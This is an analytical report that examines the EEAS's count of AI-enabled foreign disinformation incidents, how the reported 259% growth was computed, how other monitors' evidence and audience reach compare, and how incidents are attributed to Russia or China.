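| 70% | 2% | About 200 |
| 95% | 10% | About 109 |

The rates in the table are invented, since the EEAS has not published its own. Depending on the true rates, the count of 147 could be considerably too low or too high. An undercount seems more likely for generated text, because a careful operator can delete leftover prompts and edit the style. For bots, mass production and translation, the larger risk is that analysts count ordinary automation as AI.

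Ordinary users also post synthetic images, which makes it even harder to decide which incidents count as AI-enabled. *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* (2025) notes that synthetic images have become common in online spaces built for engagement, and cites research on Facebook pages that mass-produce them to gain followers and money. Operators who repost such an image may not know or care that it is synthetic. Under a yes-or-no label, the incident could still count as AI-enabled even though they never used an AI tool.

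## How was the rise from 41 to 147 computed, and what does it show?

The EEAS counted 41 AI-enabled incidents in its third report and 147 in its fourth. Dividing the increase of 106 by 41 gives 2.585, which the EEAS presents as growth of "approximately 259%". The later count is therefore about 3.6 times the earlier one.

The total number of incidents barely changed between the two reports. The third covered 505, according to the Irish Examiner, and the fourth covered 540.

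| | 2024 count | 2025 count | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All incidents | 505 | 540 | +7% |
| AI-enabled incidents | 41 | 147 | +259% |
| Incidents without an AI label | 464 | 393 | −15% |
| AI-enabled share | 8.1% | 27.2% | +19.1 percentage points |

If the share of AI-enabled incidents had stayed at 8.1%, analysts would have recorded about 44 of them in 2025. The larger sample therefore accounts for only about three of the 106 additional cases, and the rest come from the share growing by a factor of 3.4. The total number of recorded incidents was nearly constant, so operators may have run about as many operations as before and added a cloned voice or a generated picture to more of them.

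The growth rate is sensitive to small changes in the 2024 count because that count is low. A count of 42 instead of 41 would have reduced the growth from 259% to 250%. In its third report the EEAS wrote "around 41", but it dropped the "around" when it computed the growth a year later. If the 2024 count was between 39 and 43, the growth was between 242% and 277%.

### How others reported the growth

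Odessa Journal's *Social media flooded as Russian and Chinese AI operations spike across Europe* correctly gives the 147 incidents and the 259% increase, but also says that AI-based interference "nearly tripled". The count rose by a factor of 3.6, so "more than tripled" would have been correct, though imprecise. The writer may have read 259% as the ratio between the two counts, which would make the 2.6-fold rise "nearly" a tripling.

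China Observers, a research network that follows China's activities in Central and Eastern Europe, mistakenly writes that 27% of incidents involved AI-related TTPs, "a 259 percent increase from the previous year". The number of such incidents rose by 259%, but their share of all incidents rose by 235%. The mistake is easy to make because the EEAS prints 27% and 259% together in a graphic.

The Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine mistook all 540 incidents of 2025 for AI incidents and also gave a wrong figure, 180, for the previous year. The earlier period had 505 incidents, 41 of which involved AI. Because 180 is exactly a third of 540, someone may have heard that AI incidents had tripled and divided the wrong total by three. Tripling understates the growth in AI incidents, which rose about 3.6-fold, from 41 to 147.

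### Two periods, fourteen months apart

The EEAS compares 2025 with 2024, but its 2024 count covers 4 November 2023 to 4 November 2024. Both periods last about a year, and neither includes the 57 days between them, from 5 November to 31 December 2024.

In those weeks, the United States elected a president on 5 November, and Romania held the first round of its presidential election on 24 November, which its constitutional court annulled on 6 December. Kallas (2026), in *Keynote speech by HRVP Kaja Kallas at the 2026 Conference*, used Romania as her main example of AI in election interference, describing thousands of AI-powered bot accounts that flooded platforms with deepfakes in support of a pro-Russian candidate. She had also named the Romanian election when she launched the third report, according to the Irish Examiner, although that report's data ended 20 days before the vote. Moldova's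 presidential run-off on 3 November fell just inside the report's data period.

The gap also means that the growth took longer than a year. The midpoints of the two periods, 5 May 2024 and 2 July 2025, are 423 days apart, or about 14 months. If AI-enabled incidents grew at a constant rate, the factor for 12 months is 3.585 raised to the power of 365/423, or about 3.0, which is annual growth of roughly 200%.

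On the same assumption, the count for the calendar year 2024 would have been about 49 AI-enabled incidents. It could have been higher if operators used AI as heavily around the Romanian election as Kallas suggests. If it had been 60, for example, the rise to 147 would be a factor of just under 2.5. The EEAS could settle this by publishing a count for the missing weeks.

### What the EEAS counted as AI

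Growth figures also depend on whether analysts looked for the same thing in both periods, and the EEAS has described AI differently in each report.

| Report | AI-enabled incidents | Share | What the EEAS counted or described |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | No total | Unknown | One video with an AI-generated voice |
| Second | Fewer than 20 of 750 | At most 2.5% | AI-generated media |
| Third | Around 41 of 505 | 8.1% | Mainly deepfakes and bot networks |
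| Fourth | 147 of 540 | 27.2% | AI-related TTPs, including generated text |

In its pilot, the EEAS did not treat AI as a separate category and discussed the one video as a case of impersonation. The video was an animation about the supposed disadvantages of Ukraine joining NATO, which the operators passed off as an official production of the European Security and Defence College.

A year later, the EEAS counted incidents with AI-generated media and found that operators used AI mainly in two stages of an operation, creating content and establishing legitimacy. In most other incidents, they reused existing memes, screenshots and edited clips, which already took few resources. By the fourth report, the EEAS had added large-scale distribution to its description of AI use, so part of the increase since 2023 may come from counting a wider category of incidents.

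The treatment of text matters most for the comparison between 41 and 147. In its third report, the EEAS suspected that operators used AI-generated text but found this hard to confirm, whereas in the fourth it treats such use as established. If a network of fake accounts posted comments written by a language model, but no deepfakes or synthetic pictures, analysts would quite likely have applied the AI label in 2025 but not in 2024. The EEAS does not say how many of the 147 incidents involve AI only through text, and it has not recoded the older incidents.

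Knowledge about a network can have the same effect. In August 2025, Graphika exposed Falsos Amigos, the network of websites that used AI to rewrite Chinese state media articles. If the network caused any incidents before November 2024, analysts at the time had less reason to suspect AI than they would now.

The next table shows how the growth changes if the analysts overlooked some AI-enabled incidents among the 505 in the earlier sample. The numbers of overlooked incidents are assumptions.

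| AI-enabled incidents overlooked in 2024 | Corrected 2024 count | Corrected 2024 share | Factor to 147 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41 | 8.1% | 3.6 | 259% |
| 20 | 61 | 12.1% | 2.4 | 141% |
| 41 | 82 | 16.2% | 1.8 | 79% |
| 106 | 147 | 29.1% | 1.0 | 0% |

The growth would disappear only if there had also been 147 AI-enabled incidents in 2024 and the analysts had overlooked 106 of them, or 72%, while overlooking none in 2025. That is hard to believe, especially for videos, many of which ordinary viewers could recognise as fake. It is much easier to imagine that they overlooked 20 or even 41 incidents in 2024, given that the EEAS itself suspected AI text it could not confirm. In that case, it is quite possible that the number of incidents only roughly doubled.

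The table is based on the assumption that the 2025 count is complete, which it probably isn't. Missed incidents distort the growth figure only if the detection rate changes. If analysts overlooked the same percentage in both periods, the factor remains 3.6. If they recognised half of the AI-enabled incidents in 2024 and 80% in 2025, the true numbers would be 82 and about 184, a factor of 2.2. Wrongly labelled incidents can also distort the figure. If 30 of the 147 involved only ordinary bots or copied text, and the earlier count had no such errors, the factor would fall to 2.9.

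### Is the growth exponential?

Kallas described the growth in AI use as exponential, which in everyday speech means little more than "very fast". Mathematically, growth is exponential if a quantity multiplies by the same factor in every period of equal length. Two counts are not enough to establish this, because an exponential curve and a straight line can each fit any two positive numbers.

Including the second report gives three shares to compare: at most 2.5%, then 8.1%, then 27.2%. The share rose by a factor of at least 3.2 and then by 3.4, which would suggest roughly exponential growth if the periods were evenly spaced. However, the midpoints of the first two periods are only about 11 months apart, compared with 14 for the next two. Per 12 months, the share grew by a factor of at least 3.5 and then by 2.8, so its growth slowed. Growth in the number of AI-enabled incidents instead sped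 up, from a factor of at least 2.3 per 12 months to 3.0, because the second report had a much larger total of incidents. The first two periods also overlap for most of November 2023, so the same incident could be in both counts. Because of these problems and the changing definitions, we can't determine from the data whether growth is speeding up.

The share also cannot keep growing at this rate, because another rise by a factor of 3.4 would take it to 91%, leaving little room for further growth. If operators come to use AI in nearly everything they publish, the share will stop being a useful measure, and the EEAS will have to record how much AI each incident involves.

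### Chance and the changing sample

Random variation cannot explain the gap between the two counts. If AI had been equally common in both periods, about 91 of the 188 AI-enabled incidents would be in the earlier sample and 97 in the later one. Chance would typically move the earlier count by about six in either direction. The actual count, 41, is 50 below the expected value, or eight times the typical deviation.

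This calculation treats every incident as independent, although incidents from the same operation often resemble each other. As a rough check, suppose incidents came in groups of five that always shared the same label. The typical deviation would then be about 14, and a gap of 50 would still occur by chance only about once in 3,000 comparisons. So the two samples really do differ. The test can't show whether operators changed their behaviour or analysts changed how they selected and coded incidents.

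The material shows clear signs of change. The EEAS identified about 4,000 channels in its 750 incidents from 2023. The Irish Examiner gives 38,000 channels and 68,000 pieces of content for the 505 incidents in the third report. The EEAS reports 10,500 channels and about 43,000 observables for 2025. The number of channels rose more than ninefold and then fell by 72%, while the number of incidents changed far less.

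The operators' actual networks probably did not grow and shrink this much. More plausibly, analysts saved more of the accounts that merely repost content in one year than in another, or a few very large bot networks dominated the earlier sample. In its fourth report, the EEAS does not explain the drop. The number of platforms also fell, from 25 to 19, while X had 88% of the recorded activity both times.

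This could have raised or lowered the AI count. The average incident shrank from about 135 observables to about 80. One AI technique is probably enough for an incident to be labelled AI-enabled, so analysts have fewer chances to find one in a smaller incident. On its own, the smaller size should have lowered the AI count, which makes the recorded increase more striking. But analysts who save fewer copies may have more time to examine each video or article, and would then recognise AI more often.

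The targets changed as well. Ukraine accounted for almost half of the incidents in the third report, according to the Irish Examiner, but for 112 of 540, or 21%, in 2025. Moldova, which elected a new parliament that year, was the target of 94. The EEAS notes that operators used AI videos to impersonate people, particularly around this election. If operations against Moldova use AI more often than operations against Ukraine, a shift from Ukraine to Moldova raises the overall share of incidents that use AI, even if the rate for each country stays the same.

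The published figures give a rough upper limit on this effect. Even if all 94 incidents against Moldova involved AI, the other 446 would still include 53 AI-enabled incidents (about 12%), more than the 41 recorded worldwide in the earlier period. If the coding did not change, the Moldovan election could therefore explain a large part of the increase, but not all of it.

The EEAS also looked in more places in 2025. Its account of that year's work describes a new internal unit, the FIMI Situational Awareness Hub, which combines findings from inside and outside the service and turns them into early warnings. The EEAS set up monitoring for the Armenian election and extended its coverage in Africa to 16 countries and regions. It found coordinated campaigns there that glorified Burkina Faso's military leader Ibrahim Traoré, partly with AI-generated content. Analysts who start to monitor a region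 can find AI content that was already common there a year earlier. The effect on the worldwide count was probably modest, as Armenia had 18 incidents in 2025 and Côte d'Ivoire, the only sub-Saharan country among the 15 most frequent targets, had 13.

### What individual operations add

The best evidence for a real increase comes from operations that analysts followed over several years. Storm-1516 almost doubled its output in 2025. The EEAS reports that it also created five networks, with 453 websites in total, aimed at German, American, French, Moldovan and general audiences. Operation Overload published videos every day, with a peak of 20 a day.

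Still, a doubling is well short of the 3.6-fold rise. If every operation that used AI in 2024 had doubled its incidents, and nothing else had changed, the count would have risen from 41 to 82. The other 65 incidents would need a different explanation, such as operations that used AI for the first time or analysts who recognised it more often. The EEAS gives no 2024 total for Overload's videos, so we can't compute a growth factor from the more than 700 in 2025, and more videos would not necessarily mean more incidents.

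Growth in other operations is weaker evidence of increased AI use. Portal Kombat registered 26 new subdomains at the very end of 2024, after the earlier period had closed, so all the articles those subdomains published in 2025 fall in the later period. But the network mostly copies content from elsewhere. Doppelgänger set up fewer fake domains than before and did not publish more after major events. Growth was therefore uneven, and the AI total could depend heavily on a few busy operations.

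Spamouflage shows how the number of AI-enabled incidents can rise without any increase in attacks. It used poorly edited pictures to discredit dissidents until 2025, when it turned to AI-assisted videos. Analysts now label such an attack as AI-enabled, even if the target and the accusation stay the same. This kind of replacement fits the totals well, since incidents without an AI label fell by 71 while AI-enabled incidents rose by 106.

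The EEAS probably already has the material to test this explanation. Analysts could check all the videos that Storm-1516 published in both periods for cloned voices, using the same tool and threshold. The result would apply to only one operation, but neither a wider definition of AI nor a new region in the monitoring could affect it.

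## What does other evidence say about AI use and its effect?

Other organisations that monitor influence operations also describe growing use of AI, which supports the EEAS's finding that AI-enabled incidents rose from 41 to 147. They cannot confirm the size of that rise, because most of them count something other than incidents. Growing use of AI also doesn't show that real people watched or believed the material, and for most operations few seem to have watched it.

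### Counts by other organisations

The most similar count comes from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA (2025), which covered 86 FIMI operations against EU bodies and public institutions in member states between July 2024 and June 2025. It appears to report that 14.3% of them involved AI, but the wording is loose, and no whole number of cases out of 86 gives that percentage. Both 14.3% and another figure in the same chapter, 72.5%, would fit a total of 91, so ENISA may have used a slightly larger set of cases for some calculations.

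ENISA's 14.3% lies between the EEAS's shares of 8.1% for its 2024 count and 27.2% for 2025, and half of ENISA's period falls in each calendar year. If the share had jumped from 8.1% to 27.2% at New Year, with equally many cases before and after, about 15 of the 86 operations would have involved AI. ENISA's percentage amounts to about 12, which is close for such a small sample. However, the EEAS collected these 86 operations and co-wrote the chapter, so the agreement only shows that the EEAS's figures are consistent with each other. The next edition, ENISA (2026), which acknowledges the EEAS's help, likewise reports that the operators of information manipulation sets continued to adopt AI in 2025.

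Fact-checkers provide a more independent count. *After Ceuta, disinformation fuels racism and religious intolerance* (2026) is a monthly report by the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), which brings together fact-checking organisations across Europe. In September 2026, 35 of these organisations in the EU and Norway published 1,525 articles, 235 of which (15%) dealt with content created or manipulated with AI. The share was the same in June and lower in August.

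EDMO's 15% includes domestic rumours, as well as fake videos of floods and a volcanic eruption that people probably posted to earn money. Fact-checkers mostly choose claims that are already circulating, whereas EEAS analysts start from known channels. An AI video that nobody watches could therefore become part of an EEAS incident but would rarely get a fact-check. The news also affects the AI share. In August, after a migration crisis in Ceuta, claims about immigration made up 22% of all articles. If many of those claims used real footage with a false caption, the AI share could have fallen even if people posted as much AI content as before.

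Several teams have studied Operation Overload and its fake videos. CheckFirst's *Operation Overload*, which the Finnish software company published with the London non-profit Reset Tech, documents nearly 600 unique pieces of falsified content since September 2024 and more than 700 emails to newsrooms and fact-checkers. RSN's *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools* puts the exact number of pieces at 587 over eight months. According to the researchers it cites, the operators made most of them using AI, and free consumer tools drove the increase in content.

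Debunk.org, one of the targets, used forensic software to examine the content of 339 emails it had received from the operation. In *AI-powered propaganda*, it reports that the operators had altered more than half of the visual material or generated it with AI. That figure includes ordinary photo editing, so the AI share could be much lower.

In *Cheap Tricks*, a report for Graphika, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025) compared nine operations that use AI, including Overload, Doppelgänger and Spamouflage. They concluded that AI had made production faster and larger in scale, but that quality stayed low. They give no growth rate, and because they selected operations that use AI, their cases cannot show how common AI use is. Google Cloud also cites Overload as an example of synthetic media at scale.

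AI companies can see the requests people send to their models. According to Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, ChatGPT refused more than 250,000 requests for images of US politicians in the month before the 2024 election, and Meta's image generator refused 590,000. Many of these requests probably came from users who were curious or joking, and a refused request produces no propaganda with that tool, though the user may still make it with another.

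| Source | Unit | Period | Selection | AI result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEAS | Incident | January to December 2025 | Monitoring of known channels | 147 of 540 (27.2%) |
| ENISA | Operation against EU or national institutions | July 2024 to June 2025 | EEAS monitoring | 14.3% |
| EDMO | Fact-checking article | September 2026 | Choices of 35 fact-checking organisations | 235 of 1,525 (15%) |
| CheckFirst and RSN | Piece of content | Eight months from September 2024 | One operation | Most of 587 |
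| Sadek and Fulde-Hardy | Operation | Cases up to November 2025 | Documented operations that use AI | Nine cases, no rate |

### One operation, four units

The growth rates from these sources can't be averaged because the sources use different measures. For example, four organisations have each measured Operation Overload in a different way. One of them, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which researches extremism and disinformation, counted accounts in *Operation Overload's underwhelming influence and evolving tactics* (2025).

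| Source | Unit | Period | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENISA | Operations against EU or national institutions | July 2024 to June 2025 | 18 |
| ISD | Accounts on X, Bluesky and TikTok | April to June 2025 | About 300 |
| CheckFirst | Pieces of falsified content | Eight months from September 2024 | 587 |
| EEAS | Videos | January to December 2025 | More than 700 |

The last two rows are not directly comparable, because CheckFirst counted all falsified content while the EEAS estimated only the number of videos. The EEAS's figure comes to about 58 a month, a fifth lower than CheckFirst's 73 or so, but this doesn't show that Overload slowed down. The EEAS reports a significant increase in 2025.

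Growth rates also depend on whether a report counts files or incidents. RSN describes a tactic called "content amalgamation", in which the operators use AI to make several pieces of content about the same story. Suppose they publish one story as a single video with a cloned voice in the first year, and a similar story in ten versions in the second. The number of files rises by 900%, but the number of AI-enabled incidents may not rise at all, because each story could count as one incident and both involve AI.

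The number of accounts can change just as abruptly. ENISA mentions Green Cicada, a network of 5,000 AI-operated accounts on X that targeted Western European audiences. If X deleted the network, a count of AI accounts would fall by 5,000, while a count of operations would fall by one.

The sources still agree that operators are using AI more. But their agreement is weaker evidence than the number of reports suggests, because most of the reports examine the same few Russian and Chinese operations and the researchers rely on each other's investigations.

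### How many people did the material reach?

Engagement figures suggest that much of the new material had hardly any audience. The EEAS writes that AI content in 2025 remained largely low-quality and drew little organic engagement, meaning reactions from real users rather than from accounts that the operators control or rent.

ISD looked for such reactions to Overload's posts and found no substantial evidence of them. On Bluesky, the posts averaged less than one like each. On X, one bot network made all its reposts within the same minute, while another reposted once a minute for hours. One TikTok post had almost ten times as many likes as views, which real viewers could hardly have generated. A TikTok account that posed as a Euronews journalist had nearly 300,000 views, but ISD thinks bots probably produced most or all of the engagement on TikTok.

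The platforms also removed much of the material. X deleted 73% of the posts in ISD's sample, up from 20% in the previous quarter, and Bluesky and TikTok deleted more than 90%. The EEAS attributes the limited impact of AI content to operators preferring quantity over quality. For Overload, the deletions are at least as plausible an explanation. If the deletions did limit the impact, the same clumsy videos could reach more people on a platform that stopped removing them.

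View counts are poor evidence of engagement. By 2023, Shadow Play, a pro-China network of at least 30 YouTube channels, had published more than 4,500 videos with AI voiceovers and received 120 million views, but Sadek and Fulde-Hardy found that it failed to gain organic engagement. The EEAS also reports that Doppelgänger's amplifier accounts inflated its views, and that the Facebook pages of Falsos Amigos have thousands of followers but almost no interaction with individual posts.

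Average view counts can also overstate how many views a typical video gets. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) discusses Stop News, a Russian operation whose YouTube channel listed about 255,000 views for 50 videos, or 5,100 per video. One video had 63,300 of those views, and without it the average falls to about 3,900. OpenAI saw no sign that other users had shared the videos or that the media had cited them.

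Stop News also shows how an operation can appear more successful than it is. In October 2024, OpenAI placed it in Category 3 of the Breakout Scale, which rates how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts. OpenAI chose that rating mainly because several British websites seemed to be the operation's partners. VIGINUM and other researchers later found that the operators had probably invented the partnerships and exploited technical flaws to put their content on the sites. OpenAI then lowered the rating.

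### Is Storm-1516 an exception?

The EEAS calls Storm-1516 the only information manipulation set that can generate organic engagement and enter authentic public debates. According to the EEAS, its content reaches "on average" between 5,000 and 4 million views. A range that wide cannot be an average, so the two numbers are probably the approximate views of its least and most viewed items. The typical item could be close to either end. If nine videos had 5,000 views each and a tenth had 4 million, the mean would be 404,500, far more than most of the videos received.

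In its chapter on AI, however, the EEAS cites the same operation as an example of failure. It says the AI videos from Storm-1516 and Overload are easy to recognise as inauthentic and therefore have low impact and "limited engagement metrics".

The two statements can both be true if Storm-1516's AI videos do much worse than its other content. The operation also uses staged footage and paid influencers, whose followers may react sincerely to a post without knowing that someone paid for it. In that case, the 4 million views would be due more to the influencers than to AI. The EEAS does not give separate view counts for AI and non-AI content, so readers cannot check this explanation.

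A story can also spread widely when the original post gets little engagement. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy write that posts by CopyCop, another name for Storm-1516, received minimal engagement, but they also cite VIGINUM's finding that the operation achieved very high visibility. If a politician repeats a false story in their own words, millions of people may hear it without visiting the operation's website, and the likes and views on the original post would not include them.

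Something similar happened in 2023 with a false story that Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelensky had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of social media users repeated it, including members of the US Congress. DC Weekly, a website that posed as an American news outlet, was one of the sites that helped spread the story. It appears to have been an early part of the operation now known as Storm-1516.

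### A propaganda site before and after AI

Researchers identified the date DC Weekly began to use AI, which let them compare its work before and after. For *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) collected almost every article published on the site before the BBC exposed it in December 2023, and analysed the 22,889 from April to November of that year.

Until 20 September 2023, the operators copied articles almost word for word, mostly from the right-wing site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT. From that day, they published articles with new wording, but the facts, quotations and pictures still matched articles elsewhere, now largely from Fox News and Russian state media. One article published that day included a notice that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it. Other leaked notes showed that the operators had told the model to take a cynical tone towards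 the US government and NATO. They also had the model score articles for importance, presumably to help them choose which to publish.

Wack and colleagues found that the site's daily output rose to about 2.4 times its previous level after it adopted AI. The site had published less in the two months before adoption, so they used the busier period before that as the baseline to avoid overstating the increase. They also found a significant, sudden jump in weekly output at the date of adoption.

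The articles also covered more topics. Wack and colleagues measured this with entropy, which is higher when a text's content is spread more evenly across topics. Average entropy rose from 0.29 to 0.45, or by about 55%. With AI, the operators could give an ordinary news article the slant they wanted, so they no longer depended on sources that already shared their views.

Most of this output was probably filler. Wack and colleagues think that the copied and rewritten articles served mainly to make DC Weekly look like a real newspaper, so that readers would trust the invented stories among them. The site laundered just over a dozen such stories. The 2.4-fold increase in output therefore does not mean that the site ran 2.4 times as many invented stories, although the filler may have made each one more believable.

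To test whether the AI versions were less convincing, Wack and colleagues randomly selected ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period. They showed American adults articles from one period or the other and analyzed the answers of 880 participants. On a scale from one to five, participants rated how much they agreed with an article's main claim and how credible they found the website.

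Articles from both periods substantially increased agreement with their claims. The older, copied articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant. Credibility differed by only 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1 (p = 0.513). The 95% confidence interval calculated from these figures extends to about 0.05, or a fifth of a point on the original five-point scale, so a large loss of credibility is unlikely.

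This result is consistent with an earlier experiment. In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) compared articles by real foreign propagandists with text from GPT-3 and measured how many American participants agreed with the main claims. They found that GPT-3 could write highly persuasive propaganda.

The DC Weekly study covers only one website and an old language model, and newer models might persuade people more. Wack and colleagues note that the operators may have changed other things when they adopted AI, such as the number of staff, which could explain part of the higher output. Participants had to read the articles, whereas someone who comes across an unknown website can leave.

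*Propaganda Forensics* (2026), a newer study, compares articles from an influence campaign with the mainstream press, looking for vague language, opinion in place of reporting and missing sources. It also uses leaked prompts and repeated wording to determine whether AI wrote the articles and what kind of model the operators used. The paper cites Storm-1516 and its CopyCop websites as a recent example of such a campaign. This approach could improve the coding of AI text, but because it does not test readers, it cannot show whether the articles changed anyone's mind.

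The experiments and the engagement figures are compatible, because an operation's total effect depends on how many people read its content and how much it changes each reader's mind. AI articles can be persuasive and still have almost no effect if only bots read them. If DC Weekly had published 2.4 times as many articles but the same people had read the same amount, its effect would have been about the same.

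A count of incidents can give more weight to less effective operations. In ENISA's data, Overload accounts for 18 cases and Storm-1516 for five, although the EEAS considers only Storm-1516 able to engage real audiences. If Overload doubled its cases and Storm-1516 stopped completely, the total would rise by 13, but the two together would probably reach fewer people.

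## How does the EEAS attribute channels and incidents to a state?

To attribute an incident to Russia or China, EEAS analysts first have to know whose channels took part in it. They classify channels with the FIMI Exposure Matrix, introduced in the EEAS's third report. The Matrix gives fairly clear criteria for a single website or account, but the EEAS has published much less about how it attributes an incident in which state broadcasters, anonymous websites and fake accounts all spread the same story.

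### The four categories of channels

The Matrix sorts channels by how closely they are connected to a state and how openly they show that connection. The shares in the table are EEAS figures for the roughly 3,000 channels that appeared most often in the 2025 incidents.

| Category | Connection to the state | Examples | Evidence needed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official state channel | A government body or official runs it openly | Russia's foreign ministry, Chinese diplomats' accounts | Open acknowledgement by the state | 2.5% |
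| State-controlled outlet | The state has known control over a media outlet | RT, Sputnik, TASS, CGTN | Ownership, funding or editorial control | 7% |
| State-linked channel | The channel hides its ties, but the EEAS considers them proven | War on Fakes | Payments, affiliation or infrastructure that reveal the tie | 4.5% |
| State-aligned channel | The channel systematically acts in line with a state's operations, without proven control | Portal Kombat | Several behavioural clues that point the same way | 86% |

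The EEAS counts official, state-controlled and state-linked channels as attributed, and state-aligned channels as unattributed. The boundary between "linked" and "aligned" therefore matters most for the totals. A website can move from "aligned" to "linked" if a leaked contract reveals who pays for it, even though its articles stay the same.

The fourth report is inconsistent about the state-linked channels. According to its table, 14% of the mapped channels are attributed. Official and state-controlled channels make up 9.5%, and state-linked channels make up the rest, about 135 of the 3,000. However, the chapter with the network map gives the share of attributed channels, including state-linked ones, as 9% (7% Russian and 2% Chinese) and describes the other 91% as state-aligned. The EEAS may therefore have placed the state-linked channels in the unattributed group on the map. The report also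 gives no categories for the other 7,500 or so channels of 2025, which appeared in fewer incidents.

### Strong and weak evidence

In its third report, the EEAS treats financial records, direct affiliation and shared infrastructure as strong indicators of a link to a state. It is hard to argue that a website is independent if a ministry pays its owner or if its editor works for a state broadcaster.

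Infrastructure can be evidence of a link to a state, as in the case of Falsos Amigos, the network that rewrites CGTN articles with AI. Its websites depend on a subdomain of videostory.com. The EEAS reports that Global International Video Communications registered the main domain, and that CGTN and China Central Television established this state-owned company. An admirer of CGTN could copy its articles, but could not normally publish them on a subdomain that somebody else controls. Shared infrastructure is much weaker evidence if anyone can buy it, because two websites that use the same commercial hosting company may have nothing else in common.

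The EEAS considers posting patterns, common phrasing and repeated amplification weaker evidence, which analysts have to combine. In 2025, for instance, the EEAS found a network of fake accounts on X that boosted posts from both Russia-aligned Overload and China-aligned Spamouflage. Paying customers apparently gave the accounts lists of posts to promote. An analyst who had seen the accounts boost only one of the two operations could easily have concluded that they belonged to Russia or to China.

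An invented example shows how weak clues add up. Suppose a state controls one in ten suspicious channels, and 60% of controlled channels post in step with state media, compared with 20% of independent ones. A channel that does this has a 25% chance of being state-controlled. If it also shows two more clues of the same strength, the chance rises to 75%.

This calculation only works if the clues are independent. A website that automatically copies RT will post shortly after RT, use RT's phrases and promote RT's stories. Those three clues have a single cause, so the chance stays close to 25%.

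The third report also rules out attribution based on a shared narrative alone. A German blogger who opposes arms deliveries to Ukraine may agree with the Kremlin without having any contact with it. Even direct copying can lead analysts to the wrong country. The China-aligned network Paperwall translated articles from Russian sources such as *Argumenty i Fakty*, so an analyst who compared only the texts might have thought it was Russian.

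### What different sources can prove

In its third report, the EEAS cites *Attributing Information Influence Operations*, a 2022 framework that Pamment and Smith wrote for NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence (NATO StratCom COE) and the European Centre of Excellence for Countering Hybrid Threats (Hybrid CoE). The framework distinguishes technical, behavioural and contextual evidence, and adds a legal and ethical assessment. It also separates open, proprietary and classified sources, because few analysts have access to all three.

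Open sources include company registers, domain records, archived websites and leaked documents. They can prove ownership, as with videostory.com, and anyone can repeat the check. But an outsider usually cannot see who logs in to an anonymous account.

Platforms can also draw on proprietary evidence. Microsoft's *An attribution model for influence operations* (2024) gives account creation dates, email addresses and IP addresses as examples. Such data can show that one team runs many seemingly unrelated accounts, but it is less useful for identifying who hired the team. In 2025, Meta found and removed the accounts behind two campaigns in Africa, but the EEAS says only that the locally hired people involved worked "likely on behalf of Russia-based actors".

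Intercepted messages or informants may show intelligence services who gave an order. This can be the most direct proof of state control, but publishing it could expose the source, so the public often has to trust the government's conclusion. In *Attributing Information Influence Operations*, Pamment and Smith argue that governments and companies need better open-source research if they want their attributions to look objective. Hybrid CoE's *Attribution of information influence operations is broken* quotes this argument and names behavioural, contextual and legal-ethical assessments as the clearest areas for cooperation.

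EEAS analysts work with open sources, so they can document behaviour well, but they depend largely on companies, courts, journalists or governments to publish evidence of payments or orders.

### AI use as a clue to attribution

The EEAS's third report lists accounts with AI-generated content and the systematic use of AI as behavioural clues. An analyst can therefore use the same observation both to label an incident AI-enabled and to connect a channel to a state's operations, so the AI label and the attribution are not fully independent.

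Suppose two anonymous websites republish RT articles at the same pace, but one also has invented journalists with AI-generated portraits. Analysts have an additional reason to classify that website as state-aligned, and are then more likely to keep monitoring it. Its later incidents, which probably also contain AI content, can then enter the EEAS data, while the other website may never appear there.

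AI use is a weak clue on its own, since advertisers, spammers and domestic political groups can use the same tools. It is more useful when two networks leave the same unusual prompt in their files, which suggests a common operator. The EEAS does not say how much weight its analysts give to AI use. If they give it little weight, the overlap hardly affects the results.

### Grouping activity before naming anyone

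When analysts recognise an operation but do not know who runs it, they can assign its incidents to an information manipulation set (IMS) and leave the threat actor unspecified. If somebody later identifies the operator, analysts can attribute the whole set at once.

The French agency VIGINUM developed the concept, and EU DisinfoLab's *Building a common operational picture of FIMI* (2026) explains how to use it for technical attribution. Analysts first collect data on individual incidents (the tactical level), then compare narratives and infrastructure to find the operation behind them (the operational level), and finally look for the threat actor and its intent (the strategic level).

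The EEAS, VIGINUM and the German foreign office were among the paper's endorsers. The working group behind it applied the method to Russian operations against European audiences and identified five sets: Doppelgänger, Media Brands/RRN, Undercut, Storm-1516 and Overload. The Social Design Agency (SDA), a Russian company, runs the first three, but they differ in tactics, channels and focus. Analysts who sorted operations only by method might conclude that three unrelated groups ran them, while those who sorted only by operator would lose the differences that help them recognise the next incident.

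The IMS is also meant to reduce double counting. EU DisinfoLab writes that the rapid growth in incident monitoring has led to duplicate reports and an exaggerated impression of scale. Terminology is part of the problem. According to EUvsDisinfo, reports often use "incident", "operation", "campaign" and "threat actor" interchangeably, which creates confusion about who is responsible for what.

Grouping incidents can also lead to misattribution. If a copycat imitates Doppelgänger's fake newspapers and an analyst adds the incident to the Doppelgänger set, SDA gets blamed for someone else's work. This risk depends on how similar an incident must be to join a set. EU DisinfoLab shares its attribution thresholds and its methods for assigning incidents only on request, with professionals it has vetted. The secrecy makes some sense, because operators who knew the thresholds could try to stay below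 them, but it also prevents most readers from checking the assignments.

### Doppelgänger in the Matrix

Doppelgänger is a useful test of the Matrix because its operators, the EU-sanctioned companies SDA and Struktura, are known. The EEAS lists unian.st, which imitated the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN, among the domains Doppelgänger set up in 2025.

The website is clearly not an official state channel, since no Russian authority claims it. It is not a state-controlled outlet either, because it poses as somebody else's publication and hides its owner. To choose between "state-linked" and "state-aligned", an analyst needs evidence for three connections:

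1. The domain belongs to Doppelgänger. An imitated web address and the operation's usual pattern of posts on X would support this, and matching registration or server data would be stronger.
2. SDA and Struktura operate Doppelgänger. Internal documents, payments or access to the servers could prove it.
3. The two companies work for the Russian state. The US Department of Justice, which seized 32 Doppelgänger domains in September 2024, said that Russia's presidential administration directed them.

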